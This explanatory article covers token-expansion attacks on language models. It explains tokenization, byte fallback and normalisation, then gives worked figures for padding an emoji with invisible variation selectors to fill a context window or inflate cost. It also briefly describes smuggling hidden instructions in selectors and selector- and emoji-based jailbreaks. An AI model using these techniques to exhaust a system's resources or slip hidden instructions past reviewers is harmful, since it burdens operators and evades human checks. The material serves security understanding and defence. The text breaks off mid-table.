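# Token-expansion attacks: inputs that look short but fill a language model's context window

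## How text becomes tokens, and why tokens run out

A token-expansion attack is an input to a large language model that looks short to a person but turns into a very large number of tokens, the units in which the model reads text. The input may be a single emoji or a document that looks like an ordinary contract. It can use up the space the model has for reading and increase the operator's costs.

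A token-expansion attack does its damage through the length of a text alone. Unlike prompt injection, it does not need hidden instructions for the model to follow. The attack is possible because people, ordinary software and language models measure length in different units.

### Four measures of length

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode, the standard nearly all software uses for this, gives every character a number called a code point, written as U+ followed by hexadecimal digits. The letter a is U+0061. Many code points are invisible on screen and only affect how neighbouring characters look. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025), a written version of a video lecture by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, reports that version 15.1 of the standard, from September 2023, covers 149,813 characters in 161 scripts.

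Files and network connections carry bytes, each with a value from 0 to 255, so software needs a rule for writing code points as bytes. The usual rule is UTF-8. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) cites a count in which 98.5% of websites used it in 2025. UTF-8 uses one byte for an unaccented English letter, a digit or a common punctuation mark. Accented Latin letters, Greek, Cyrillic, Hebrew and Arabic mostly take two bytes per code point. Devanagari, Chinese, Japanese and Korean mostly take three, and most emoji take four, the maximum.

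JavaScript, Java and Windows internally use another encoding, UTF-16, which works in units of two bytes. Code points up to U+FFFF take one unit and higher ones take two. The length of a string in JavaScript, the language of most web forms, is its number of UTF-16 units, while in Python it is the number of code points.

A visible character is what a reader takes for one character. Unicode calls it a grapheme cluster, and it may consist of many code points. The family emoji, for example, consists of four emoji (man, woman, girl, boy) with an invisible code point, the zero-width joiner (U+200D), between each and the next. Software that supports the combination draws it as one picture.

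| Text | Visible characters | Code points | UTF-16 units | UTF-8 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| é | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 🚀 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 👨‍👩‍👧‍👦 | 1 | 7 | 11 | 25 |

Unicode also lets a writer compose é from a plain e and a separate accent, U+0301. The result looks the same but has two code points and three bytes.

A website's 100-character comment limit is strict if its programmers count bytes, but barely restricts the input's size if they count visible characters. Unicode sets no maximum on how many code points one visible character may contain, so an attacker can attach thousands of invisible ones, such as variation selectors, to a single emoji.

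### Byte-pair encoding

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model uses each number to look up a row of learned values, and all its later computation starts from those rows.

Karpathy and Turgutlu give two reasons not to use Unicode code points as tokens, even though code points are already numbers: there are about 150,000 of them, and the standard keeps changing. Bytes avoid both problems, because 256 byte values can encode any text in any language. But a model that read bytes would need several steps for most English words, and it can only take a limited number of steps into account.

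Byte-pair encoding, or BPE, is the usual compromise. It begins with the 256 bytes and adds longer pieces to the vocabulary wherever the training text repeats itself. The procedure is short:

1. Write the training text as a sequence of bytes, each of which is one token.
2. Count every pair of neighbouring tokens.
3. Make the most frequent pair a new token, and replace the pair with it wherever it occurs.
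4. Go back to step 2, until the vocabulary has the intended size.

In this example, the training text is only "the then them ☃". The snowman, U+2603, consists of the three bytes E2, 98 and 83 in hexadecimal. The sign ␣ stands for a space.

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Text after the merge | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | t h e ␣ t h e n ␣ t h e m ␣ E2 98 83 | 17 |
| first | t + h, 3 times | th e ␣ th e n ␣ th e m ␣ E2 98 83 | 14 |
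| second | th + e, 3 times | the ␣ the n ␣ the m ␣ E2 98 83 | 11 |
| third | ␣ + the, 2 times | the ␣the n ␣the m ␣ E2 98 83 | 9 |

At the first merge, h + e is as frequent as t + h, and the example merges whichever comes first. After the third merge, no pair occurs more than once. The word "the" is now one token, with or without its space. The snowman still takes three tokens because it appeared only once, so none of its byte pairs was ever the most frequent.

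Real tokenizers learn merges the same way from enormous collections of text, and most first split that text into word-like chunks so that no merge runs across two words. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model that popularized byte-level BPE, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens: the 256 bytes, 50,000 merges and one special marker. Tokens 0 to 255 are the single bytes, and " the", with the space, is token 262, so it was the seventh merge. The longer and rarer word "Tokenization" takes two tokens. Karpathy and Turgutlu found that 127 is one token in GPT-2 while 677 is two, because of what the training text happened to contain.

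After training, the list of merges is fixed. To tokenize new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the merges in the order it learned them. Ordinary English shrinks to about one token for every four characters, by the usual rule of thumb. Text unlike anything in the training data hardly shrinks at all. GPT-2's vocabulary has fewer entries than Unicode has characters, so it cannot give each character its own token, and most of its entries are fragments of common words.

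For some rare symbols, a tokenizer merges only part of the byte sequence. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tokenizer splits the rocket emoji, whose bytes are F0 9F 9A 80, into three tokens. The first covers F0 9F, a pair that begins most emoji and was therefore frequent enough to be merged. The other two bytes each remain a separate token. Firestone and colleagues show the same partial merging in running text with the opening word of the Rigveda. A tokenizer that OpenAI used for GPT-4, cl100k_base, splits the word's nine code points into more than nine tokens. The first, E0 A4, contains two of a letter's three bytes and represents no character without the next token. For comparison, they use two Serbian words in Cyrillic script, twelve code points long, which the tokenizer of the Chinese model Qwen3 encodes as five tokens.

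A tokenizer that works on bytes never produces more tokens than the text has bytes, and no code point is longer than four bytes, so none becomes more than four tokens. "Expansion" is therefore in one respect a misleading word, because the attacker is choosing text that the tokenizer cannot compress. An expansion ratio, meaning tokens produced per unit of input, is meaningless unless the unit is stated. The rocket emoji yields three tokens per visible character but only 0.75 per byte, while the word "the" yields one token for three bytes, or 0.33 per byte.

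Token counts are also hard to estimate in advance because the count for a text is not always the sum of the counts for its parts. In the small example above, a space is one token and "the" is one token, but a space followed by "the" is also one token. Firestone and colleagues prove that tokenizing two pieces of text separately and joining the results need not give the same tokens as tokenizing the whole. An exact count therefore requires running the tokenizer on the complete text.

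### Byte fallback

Some tokenizers reach a similar result by building their vocabulary from code points instead of bytes. SentencePiece, an open-source tokenizer library from Google, normally works this way. The tokenizer's designers decide what share of the characters in the training text the vocabulary must cover, and the rarest characters are left out. Firestone and colleagues point out that acceptable coverage takes thousands of starting entries, while a byte vocabulary needs only 256.

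When a character is outside the vocabulary, the tokenizer can refuse the text, drop the character or replace it. Early systems often replaced every unknown character with the same "unknown" token. This took only one token per character, but it gave the model the same input for a rare Chinese character and a rare emoji. Byte fallback avoids this problem by reserving 256 tokens, one for each possible byte. The tokenizer encodes any character missing from the vocabulary in UTF-8, using one token per byte. Meta's Llama 2 used byte fallback.

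If a tokenizer falls back to bytes for characters missing from its vocabulary, a missing snowman takes three tokens and a missing emoji takes four. BPE on bytes may take one fewer when it has a merge such as F0 9F. Both designs can encode any text, but they use more tokens for rare characters, and attackers exploit this.

### What providers and models measure in tokens

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. The operator's standing instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and the answer the model is writing must all fit in it. GPT-2 had a window of 1,024 tokens, and the leading models of late 2026 have about a thousand times as much. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists one million tokens for all its current Claude models, and OpenAI's *Compare models* page lists 1,050,000 for its two newest models.

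| Model | Context window (tokens) | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 | $8 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,000,000 | $4 | $20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,000,000 | $2 | $10 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,050,000 | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1,050,000 | $2 | $10 |

Input cannot fill the whole window. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page sets the maximum input for that model, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, at 922,000 tokens, leaving 128,000 of the 1,050,000 for the answer. By the rule of thumb, a million tokens holds around four million characters of ordinary English, or well over a thousand printed pages, but only one megabyte of text that the tokenizer cannot compress.

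Providers also charge by the token. Filling the context window of Claude Fable 5.2 once costs $8 for input alone, whether the tokens come from a novel or from invisible code points. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that Astra's standard rate applies only to inputs of fewer than 272,000 tokens, so token expansion can push an input out of the standard rate. Providers give a large discount on text that they have processed recently and kept in a cache. Cached input costs $0.40 per million tokens on Astra, and $0.20 on Fable 5.2 according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. The discount applies only from the second reading onwards, and OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens to write Astra's input to the cache, which is more than the ordinary input price.

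Providers also set rate limits, which cap how many tokens a customer may use per minute. OpenAI's limit for both of its newest models is one million tokens on the Build tier, four million on Launch and 40 million on Grow. On the Build tier, a single request that nearly fills the context window uses nearly all of that minute's allowance, so the customer's other requests have to wait.

The prices reflect computing work, part of which grows faster than the token count. Some of the work doubles when the number of tokens doubles, because every token passes through all the model's layers. But models of this kind also use a mechanism called attention, in which each token draws on the tokens before it. In the standard form, where every token attends to itself and to all earlier ones, an input of n tokens requires n(n + 1)/2 comparisons in each pass. That is about half a million comparisons for 1,000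 tokens and about five billion for 100,000, so a hundred times as many tokens require about ten thousand times as many comparisons. Designs that restrict attention to part of the text slow this growth, but they don't reduce the work that grows in proportion to the token count.

### Agents

An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with access to tools. The program sends the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web search, a file reader, an email account or a command line. The model outputs a request to use one of them. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model for the next step. The loop ends when the model marks the task as finished or the program stops it. Unlike a chatbot, which mostly reads what its user types, an agent reads web pages, messages and files that strangers wrote and that its user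 may never see.

The loop also makes long sessions more expensive. Oz's *How to Cut Claude Token Costs* explains that each turn sends the whole conversation again, so the bill grows with the square of the session's length. If every step adds m tokens, then over k steps the model reads m + 2m + … + km tokens, or m × k(k + 1)/2. Ten steps of 2,000 tokens each leave a conversation of 20,000 tokens, but the model has read 110,000. If a tool result early in the session is oversized, the model reads it again at every later step. Caching makes the repeated readings cheaper, but a cached token takes up as much of the context window as a new one.

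## How many tokens one character can become

Attackers look for text with a high expansion ratio because it fits many tokens into an input that looks short to a reader or passes a length limit. The maximum ratio depends on the unit used to measure length.

### The byte ceiling

The ceiling of one token per byte follows from the way byte-pair encoding works. A text of B bytes starts as B tokens, and every merge lowers the count by one. After M merges, the number of tokens is

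T = B − M.

M can be zero but never negative, so T never exceeds B. Most tokenizers first split the text into word-like chunks, which prevents some merges but adds no bytes.

Byte fallback has the same maximum of one token per byte, which only characters outside the vocabulary can reach. Firestone and colleagues sorted ten families of models by tokenizer and found that every family uses one of the two designs. Qwen, Llama 3 and OpenAI's models since GPT-2 work on bytes, while Mistral, Mixtral and the first three generations of Google's Gemma use byte fallback. Anthropic does not publish Claude's tokenizer, so outsiders can only count its tokens through the company's interface.

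A single code point can become at most as many tokens as it has bytes, which is never more than four. Although this number is a maximum, *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (Kim and Jung, 2026) calls it the code point's "encoding floor", meaning the number of tokens a tokenizer falls back to when it has no suitable merge.

For comparison, OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* also puts English at about four characters per token. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, measured slightly better compression. On English web text, the tokenizers of three current Chinese models (Qwen3.8, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash and MiniCPM5-2B) averaged between 4.43 and 4.68 bytes per token. Nearly every character in English text is a single byte, so the rule of thumb gives the same ratio for every unit:

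| Unit of length | Tokens per unit, ordinary English | Maximum tokens per unit | Maximum compared with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTF-8 byte | 0.25 | 1 | 4 times |
| UTF-16 unit | 0.25 | 3 | 12 times |
| Code point | 0.25 | 4 | 16 times |
| Visible character | 0.25 | no limit | no limit |

A UTF-16 unit can produce at most three tokens, because a code point up to U+FFFF takes one unit and at most three bytes. An emoji code point above U+FFFF takes four bytes but two units, so it can produce only two tokens per unit. The family emoji, a single visible character, has 25 bytes and can become up to 25 tokens. Longer sequences can produce far more.

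The last column of the table also depends on how well a tokenizer compresses English. When Anthropic changed Claude's tokenizer with Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it told customers to expect 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens for the same input. Simon Willison, in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, measured 1.46 times as many on one English system prompt. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, counted 84,000 tokens for a set of English news texts with the tokenizer that Opus 5.5 and other recent Claude models share, and 52,000 to 54,000 with other companies' tokenizers. If Claude's tokenizer also has a ceiling of one token per byte, hostile text can take less than three times as many tokens as English of the same size, but only because the English takes more tokens than it does with other tokenizers.

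Text can reach the maximum of one token per byte without any unusual characters. Zhang and colleagues note that Qwen3.8's tokenizer gives every digit its own token, so a file of only digits has as many tokens as bytes. MiniMax's tokenizer puts up to three digits in one token, so the same file has about a third as many tokens.

The ceiling also means that an attacker has to send at least W bytes to fill W tokens of a context window. A million tokens therefore take at least a megabyte, or at least 250,000 code points, although all those code points may belong to one visible character. Token expansion can hide a text's length from a reader, or from a program that counts visible characters, but it cannot make the file small.

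This minimum has two exceptions. One is that chat software adds tokens to each message, for example to mark who is speaking. Serval measured this overhead for Claude by sending messages that contained one, two or three copies of a text, and repeated this for seven texts. If a text has t tokens and the overhead is h, one copy uses h + t tokens and two copies use h + 2t, so h is twice the first count minus the second. The overhead was seven tokens for every text, which is negligible for an input large enough to fill a context window. The other exception is normalisation, which can matter more and depends on the tokenizer.

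### Characters with their own token

Few code points reach the maximum of four tokens, and how many come close depends on the vocabulary. In March 2025 the mathematician John D. Cook compared the GPT-3.5 tokenizer's 100,256 tokens with Unicode's 155,063 characters. At least 54,807 characters could not have their own token.

Most of the vocabulary consists of words and parts of words, so the real number is much higher. Cook found that most characters up to U+FFFF take two or three tokens. The snowman takes two because the tokenizer merges only its first two bytes, as it does with the rocket emoji.

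Cook reports that 3,404 characters above U+FFFF take a single token each and the others take two, three or four. That count is probably too high. Unicode has fewer than 3,404 emoji code points, and the other characters in this range are mostly ancient scripts, rare Chinese characters and special symbols. If a popular emoji such as the rocket needs three tokens, it is unlikely that so many of these characters need only one.

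Newer vocabularies are larger. OpenAI's o200k_base, the tokenizer of GPT-4o and GPT-5, has 200,019 tokens, more than the number of characters in Unicode, but not every character has its own token. Kim and Jung counted how many Korean, Chinese and Japanese characters have their own token in three tokenizers. They also measured how often these characters break into three or more tokens in ordinary translated sentences.

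| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Korean characters with a token | Chinese characters with a token | Japanese kana with a token | Occurrences split into three or more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o200k_base (OpenAI) | 200,019 | 700 | 2,527 | 153 | 0.08% |
| Tekken (Mistral) | 131,072 | 832 | 1,599 | 156 | 0.20% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 151,665 | 2,512 | 8,804 | 180 | 0.52% |

o200k_base has single tokens for 2,527 of the roughly 100,000 Chinese characters in Unicode, or about one in forty. These include the characters people use most, so ordinary writers hardly notice the limit, but an attacker can write a text using only the others.

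GPT-4o's tokenizer needs the maximum of four tokens for each letter of Sidetic, the script of a language that died out in Anatolia about two thousand years ago.

### Characters that grow before tokenizing

Normalisation rewrites text that Unicode can encode in several ways, such as é, in one standard form. Of the four standard forms, NFC and NFKC matter most here. NFC combines a letter and its accent into one code point where it can. NFKC also replaces special versions of characters with plain ones, such as the single-character ligature ﬁ with the letters f and i. Hugging Face's *Normalizers* documents optional normalisation steps that developers can build into a tokenizer.

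If a tokenizer normalises its input, the byte ceiling applies to the text after rewriting, which may be longer than the text that arrived. The Unicode Consortium's *Normalization* page lists the worst cases. Under NFKC it is U+FDFA (ﷺ), a single character for the Arabic blessing that Muslims add after the name of the prophet Muhammad. The calculation is short:

1. The original character takes three bytes, so without normalisation it can produce at most three tokens.
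2. NFKC writes the phrase out in 18 code points: 15 Arabic letters and three spaces.
3. Each letter takes two bytes and each space takes one, which makes 15 × 2 + 3 = 33 bytes.
4. The text is now 18 times as long in code points and 11 times as long in bytes, and its ceiling is 33 tokens.

In practice the count would be lower, because Arabic letters are common enough for most tokenizers to merge. Zhang and colleagues measured 5.85 bytes per token on Arabic web text with Qwen3.8's tokenizer and 2.00 with MiniCPM5's. At these rates, 33 bytes would be about six tokens with Qwen3.8's tokenizer and about 16 with MiniCPM5's. The phrase is also a fixed formula common in Arabic texts, so a tokenizer may well have longer merges for it.

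NFC can also lengthen a text, but to at most three times its size in bytes. The Unicode Consortium's example is U+1D160, a musical eighth note. NFC splits it into three code points of four bytes each, which raises its maximum from four tokens to twelve. Musical symbols are rare in training text, so a tokenizer would probably merge few of these bytes. The eighth note may therefore become as many tokens under NFC as the Arabic phrase does under NFKC, although it grows much less in bytes.

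Whether this happens depends on the tokenizer. Google's SentencePiece library applies a variant of NFKC by default, according to its documentation, *Use custom normalization rule*. Developers can switch this off with the "identity" setting. The library stores their choice in the model file, so the same rule applies wherever the model runs. Google's older T5 models kept the default, while Meta chose "identity" for Llama 2. The Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 tokenizers apply NFC.

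Cook's count shows that the GPT-3.5 tokenizer does not normalise text. He found that every character has its own sequence of tokens, apart from the replacement character and code points that are not valid characters by themselves. If the tokenizer normalised text, certain duplicate Chinese characters would have the same tokens as their standard counterparts, because all four normalisation forms replace the duplicates with the standard characters.

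Among the tokenizers that normalise, NFC lowers the minimum size of an attack on a million-token window from a megabyte to about 330 kilobytes, and NFKC lowers it to about 90. Few current language models appear to use NFKC inside the tokenizer, but a developer may apply it to the text beforehand. If the length check runs before that step, a prompt could pass the check and then grow. *Late-Unicode normalisation as a DoS primitive*, a post by a security researcher, describes three vulnerabilities the researcher found in programs that checked the length of their input before normalising it: NVIDIA's NeMo toolkit, the video recorder software Frigate and the Yeti security platform. None of the three cases concerned token counts. The post gives the growth for a megabyte of U+FDFA as 18 megabytes, but that is the factor for code points, and in UTF-8 the result is 11 megabytes.

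### Why rare scripts and symbols fragment

Because merges follow frequency, a tokenizer's training text determines which characters take few tokens. Serval tested this by training several tokenizers on English and French parliamentary debates, varying only the share of French. Each had a vocabulary of 50,000 and the same amount of training text. With no French in the training text, French sentences took about 1.8 times as many tokens as their English equivalents. With 25% French, the ratio fell to 1.17. Raising the share from 25% to 75% reduced French token counts by only another 2.3% and increased English counts by 3.8%, because the two languages compete for the same vocabulary.

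*Data Mixture Inference*, a 2024 paper, uses a tokenizer's list of merges to estimate the shares of ten languages in its training text, with far less error than random guessing. The paper also reports that developers usually set the character coverage of SentencePiece tokenizers to about 99.95%. This setting leaves only one in every 2,000 characters of the training text to byte fallback, but it can exclude a large part of Unicode from the vocabulary.

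Zhang and colleagues ran 540 megabytes of public text in 33 languages through the Qwen3.8 tokenizer to find which characters get split. They counted the tokens that hold a single byte of a longer character. These made up 0.003% of the tokens in Russian text, 0.44% in Chinese and 1.3% in Korean, but 45% in Amharic, a language of Ethiopia. In Chinese they came mostly from rare characters, and in Korean mostly from syllables missing from the tokenizer's vocabulary. In program code, the main source was control characters left over from faulty text conversion, followed by emoji. In mathematical text, a quarter of the single-byte tokens came from codes left over from an old symbol font.

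Even symbols that specialists use every day can split into several tokens. Patel (2026) found in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* that a tokenizer with 131,072 entries broke logic symbols such as ⊕ and ≠ into rare tokens. Patel wrote them as "XOR" and "!=" in the training data instead.

### Differences between languages

For some languages, ordinary text already comes close to the byte ceiling. The following ratios convert the measurements of Zhang and colleagues into tokens per byte, so that 1.00 is the maximum:

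| Language | Qwen3.8 | MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | MiniCPM5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (web) | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Russian | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Thai | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Khmer | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Sinhala | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Armenian | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Amharic | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

With MiniCPM5, more than 99% of the tokens in Sinhala text are single bytes, so an attacker could hardly make a text of the same size in bytes use more tokens. Qwen3.8 uses less than a third as many tokens for Sinhala. Thai and Sinhala characters take three bytes each, but Qwen3.8 fits more than ten bytes of Thai into an average token. A high ratio of tokens to text is therefore not enough to tell an attack from a letter written in Sinhala.

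Most research compares whole translations instead of bytes. A language's token premium is the number of tokens in a translated text divided by the number in the English version. Petrov and colleagues drew attention to it in 2023 by reporting premiums of up to 15 for Shan, a language of Myanmar, on OpenAI's cl100k_base tokenizer. Kim and Jung calculate that, at a premium of 15, a window of 128,000 tokens holds only as much Shan text as about 8,500 tokens of English. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives a higher premium of 19 for the older tokenizer of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

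The same paper reports that the multilingual version of BERT, an early Google model, encodes Shan more than twice as efficiently as English. This is probably because BERT's tokenizer can replace text with an "unknown" token, which loses the original text. *Inherited Weights* (2026) left out its results for the Brazilian tokenizer Tucano in some non-Latin scripts, where Tucano had replaced up to half of the text this way.

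A premium of 15 does not contradict the limit of about four times per byte, because a translation can also take more bytes than the original. Serval measured premiums on professional translations of 123 news documents with the tokenizers of recent models:

| Language | o200k_base | Llama 3 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek | Gemma 3 | Tekken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.36 | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.55 | 1.41 | 1.31 |
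| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.40 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 2.63 | 4.56 | 2.90 | 1.34 | 1.84 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 8.50 | 6.27 | 6.46 | 2.43 | 14.32 |

If Khmer uses at most four to five times as many tokens per byte as English, a premium of 14.32 means that the Khmer translation is about three times as long in bytes as the English text. That is plausible, because each Khmer character takes three bytes.

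The gap has narrowed considerably for languages with many speakers. According to *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026), the premium for Hindi fell from 4.78 on cl100k_base to 1.57 on its successor, o200k_base. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) compared eleven tokenizers on African languages and found a similar drop between two generations of Meta's models. The average premium for Amharic and Tigrinya, which share the Ethiopic script, fell from 9.26 on Llama 3.1 to 3.24 on Llama 4. Llama 4 has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, up from 128,000, and Meta trained it on ten times as much multilingual text.

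The premium depends heavily on the script. On o200k_base, Somide found a premium of 1.98 for Bambara in Latin letters and 8.92 for text in N'Ko, a script for Bambara and related West African languages. Languages written in Latin letters can also have high premiums. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found that Yoruba, which uses the Latin alphabet with added accents and dots, had the highest premium of all the languages tested on GPT-4o.

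Large vocabularies have not helped every script. Gemma 4's tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, had a premium of 2.47 for Amharic, compared with 7.36 for o200k_base. Its premium for N'Ko was still 8.73, and of the eleven tokenizers, only Qwen 3's had a clearly lower one, at 5.96.

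## One emoji with thousands of invisible characters

The visible character is the only unit of length that can contain any number of tokens, so the strongest token-expansion attack puts all its text into a single one, usually an emoji. After the emoji, the attacker adds invisible code points called variation selectors, which Unicode provides to control how the preceding character looks.

### Variation selectors

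Some symbols have a plain form and a colourful one. Software draws the telephone sign U+260E as a black symbol if the variation selector U+FE0E follows it, and as an emoji if U+FE0F does. Other selectors distinguish variants of Chinese characters or mathematical signs. Unicode has 16 selectors from U+FE00 to U+FE0F and another 240 from U+E0100 to U+E01EF. According to the reference page *Variation selectors*, those in the first range take three bytes each in UTF-8 and those in the second take four.

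A selector has a visible effect only in combinations that Unicode lists. After any other character, it changes nothing on screen and is normally invisible, according to *Special Areas and Format Characters*, a chapter of the Unicode Consortium's standard. Programs should still keep it, because Unicode adds combinations over time and a newer program that receives the text may recognize one that an older program did not. Selectors therefore survive copying and pasting.

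The selectors also survive normalisation, partly because they can preserve the shapes of certain Chinese characters. Normalisation replaces 1,002 duplicate Chinese characters with standard ones, so a writer who needs a duplicate's shape can use the standard character with a selector instead. This works only if normalisation keeps the selector. In *A deep dive into unicode and string matching*, Felix confirmed that the database PostgreSQL does keep it. An eight-character name with eight selectors had 16 code points both before and after normalisation, in each of the four standard forms.

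### Butler's demonstration

In February 2025 the programmer Paul Butler read a comment on the discussion site Hacker News, which suggested that a single emoji could in theory hold unlimited data if its author used zero-width joiners. Butler (2025), in *Smuggling arbitrary data through an emoji*, described a simpler method. A byte has 256 possible values and Unicode has 256 variation selectors, so each selector can stand for one byte:

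1. Write the message as bytes. In hexadecimal, "hello" is 68 65 6C 6C 6F.
2. Replace each byte with a selector. Values from 0 to 15 use the range that starts at U+FE00, and values from 16 to 255 use the range that starts at U+E0100.
3. Place the selectors after any visible character.

The letter h has the value 104. Subtracting 16 leaves 88, or 58 in hexadecimal, so its selector is U+E0158. The word "hello" becomes U+E0158, U+E0155, U+E015C, U+E015C and U+E015F. Butler put these five selectors after a smiley. The smiley looked the same but now consisted of six code points and 24 bytes.

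Butler noted that Unicode had no specific rule about several selectors in a row, though it implied that software should ignore them when drawing the text. Felix put all 16 selectors of the first range after a telephone sign and got one visible character with 17 code points, and the same method works with thousands of selectors.

When readers asked how language models handle such text, Butler replied that tokenizers generally seem to keep the selectors as tokens, using OpenAI's public tokenizer page as a check. Models mostly did not try to decode the message on their own, but Google's Gemini 2 Flash and Anthropic's Claude decoded it when they could run code. They almost certainly needed the selectors to do this, so the software that passed Butler's text to these two models evidently did not strip them out.

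The selectors in a token-expansion attack need not encode a message. They can be random or all the same, because only their number matters. FireTail's *Peek a boo 🫣 emoji smuggling and modern LLMs* (2026) describes how attackers can also use these invisible characters to hide instructions that a model may follow but a human reviewer cannot see. Wei, Liu and Erichson's *Emoji Attack* (2025) uses a different technique, inserting emoji into harmful text to split its words into unusual tokens so that a model checking the text for safety would misjudge it.

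### New rules for repeated selectors

Unicode has since begun to restrict long chains of selectors. In *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026) proposed that only the first selector after a suitable character should count as part of a variation sequence. They were responding to other organisations' plans to use selectors to attach invisible metadata to plain text. Under their proposal, software should treat each further selector as misplaced and draw the sign for a missing character, often an empty box. Butler's smiley would then be followed by four boxes, and an emoji with 10,000 selectors by 9,999.

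The committee that maintains the standard adopted a revised version in April 2026. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 187* (2026), Mark Davis thought the recommendation to make misplaced selectors visible should be stronger. Markus Scherer replied that earlier drafts with stronger language had failed to win consensus because of many difficult edge cases. The change is part of Unicode 18.0, scheduled for September 2026. The draft release notes, *Unicode 18.0.0* (Unicode Consortium, 2026), list new definitions and requirements for the use of selectors.

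Drawing boxes would reveal the hidden selectors, at least in software that follows the recommendation. It would not reduce the number of tokens, because the selectors would still reach the tokenizer. It would also help only when a person looks at the text, and people don't look at much of what agents read.

### Tokens per selector

A code point can't become more tokens than it has bytes, so a selector can become at most three or four tokens. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) counted the tokens for all 256 selectors with several tokenizers in *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models*. The averages in the last column are calculated from their percentages.

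| Tokenizer | 1 token | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens | Average tokens per selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 0.39% | 5.86% | 1.56% | 92.19% | 3.86 |
| Llama 2 | 0.39% | 0% | 5.86% | 93.75% | 3.93 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.78% | 0% | 5.47% | 93.75% | 3.92 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.25% | 2.73% | 91.02% | 0% | 2.85 |

For Llama 2 and Mistral, 93.75% of the 256 selectors is 240, the number in the second range, so every four-byte selector reaches the maximum of four tokens. With Llama 2's and GPT-4's tokenizers, only one selector has its own token, and an attacker would avoid it. It is probably U+FE0F, which is common in ordinary text because it requests the emoji form of a symbol.

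The figures for Llama 3.1 are probably too low. Gao and colleagues list the token IDs for three sample selectors of four bytes each. For Llama 3.1, they list three IDs per selector, all below 256. In its vocabulary, as in GPT-2's, each of these IDs stands for a single byte, and three bytes cannot encode a four-byte character. The most likely explanation is that the count missed one token per selector, in which case Llama 3.1 also uses four tokens for most selectors.

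These tokenizers date from 2024 or earlier, and a newer vocabulary could contain merges that lower the token count. Not every invisible character adds many tokens. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) compared invisible characters with emoji on several tokenizers. Emoji more often added two or three tokens to a text, while invisible characters more often added four or none. An attacker who knows the target's tokenizer can test characters in advance and use only those that add many tokens.

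In a study of how to make models answer harmful questions, Gao and colleagues appended 800 selectors to each question for Llama 2. At an average of 3.93 tokens each, the selectors used about 3,100 tokens, or three quarters of the model's 4,096-token context window. They added only about three kilobytes of text, and the question looked unchanged on screen.

### Filling a million-token window

The same calculation works for the much larger windows of current models. If each selector takes four bytes, the size of the attack depends on how many tokens the tokenizer makes of it:

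| Tokens per selector | Selectors for a million tokens | Size in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 250,000 | 1 MB |
| 3 | 333,333 | 1.3 MB |
| 2 | 500,000 | 2 MB |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 4 MB |

The file in the last row is as large as a million tokens of ordinary English, so the attacker's only advantage is that the text is invisible. With a tokenizer like GPT-4's and an even mix of all 256 selectors, about 259,000 selectors, or just over one megabyte, would produce a million tokens.

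An attacker may not want to fill the window. About 25,000 selectors take up 100 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photo, and can add 100,000 tokens to a conversation.

Whether a length limit stops the attack depends on what the limit counts. The next table assumes a limit of 10,000 units and an input of one emoji followed by four-byte selectors. The table leaves out the emoji's own few tokens.

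| Unit that the limit counts | Selectors that fit | Tokens, at four per selector |
|---|---|---|
| UTF-8 bytes | 2,499 | 9,996 |
| UTF-16 units | 4,999 | 19,996 |
| Code points | 9,999 | 39,996 |
| Visible characters | no limit | no limit |

For comparison, 10,000 units of English are about 2,500 tokens, whichever unit the limit counts.

When a limit counts UTF-16 units, three-byte selectors can produce more tokens than four-byte ones because each takes only one unit. Llama 2's tokenizer uses three tokens for nearly all of the three-byte selectors, so the 9,998 that would fit would produce almost 30,000 tokens.

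Felix's database test shows that even a limit counted in code points can be effective if it is low. PostgreSQL counted every selector towards a column's 32-character maximum and rejected a name when the selectors pushed it over that limit.

### Joiners, tag characters and stacked accents

Code points other than variation selectors can also follow a single character in large numbers. They too produce at most one token per byte, but some are easier to notice than others.

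| Code points | Bytes each | Maximum tokens each | Appearance when many follow one emoji |
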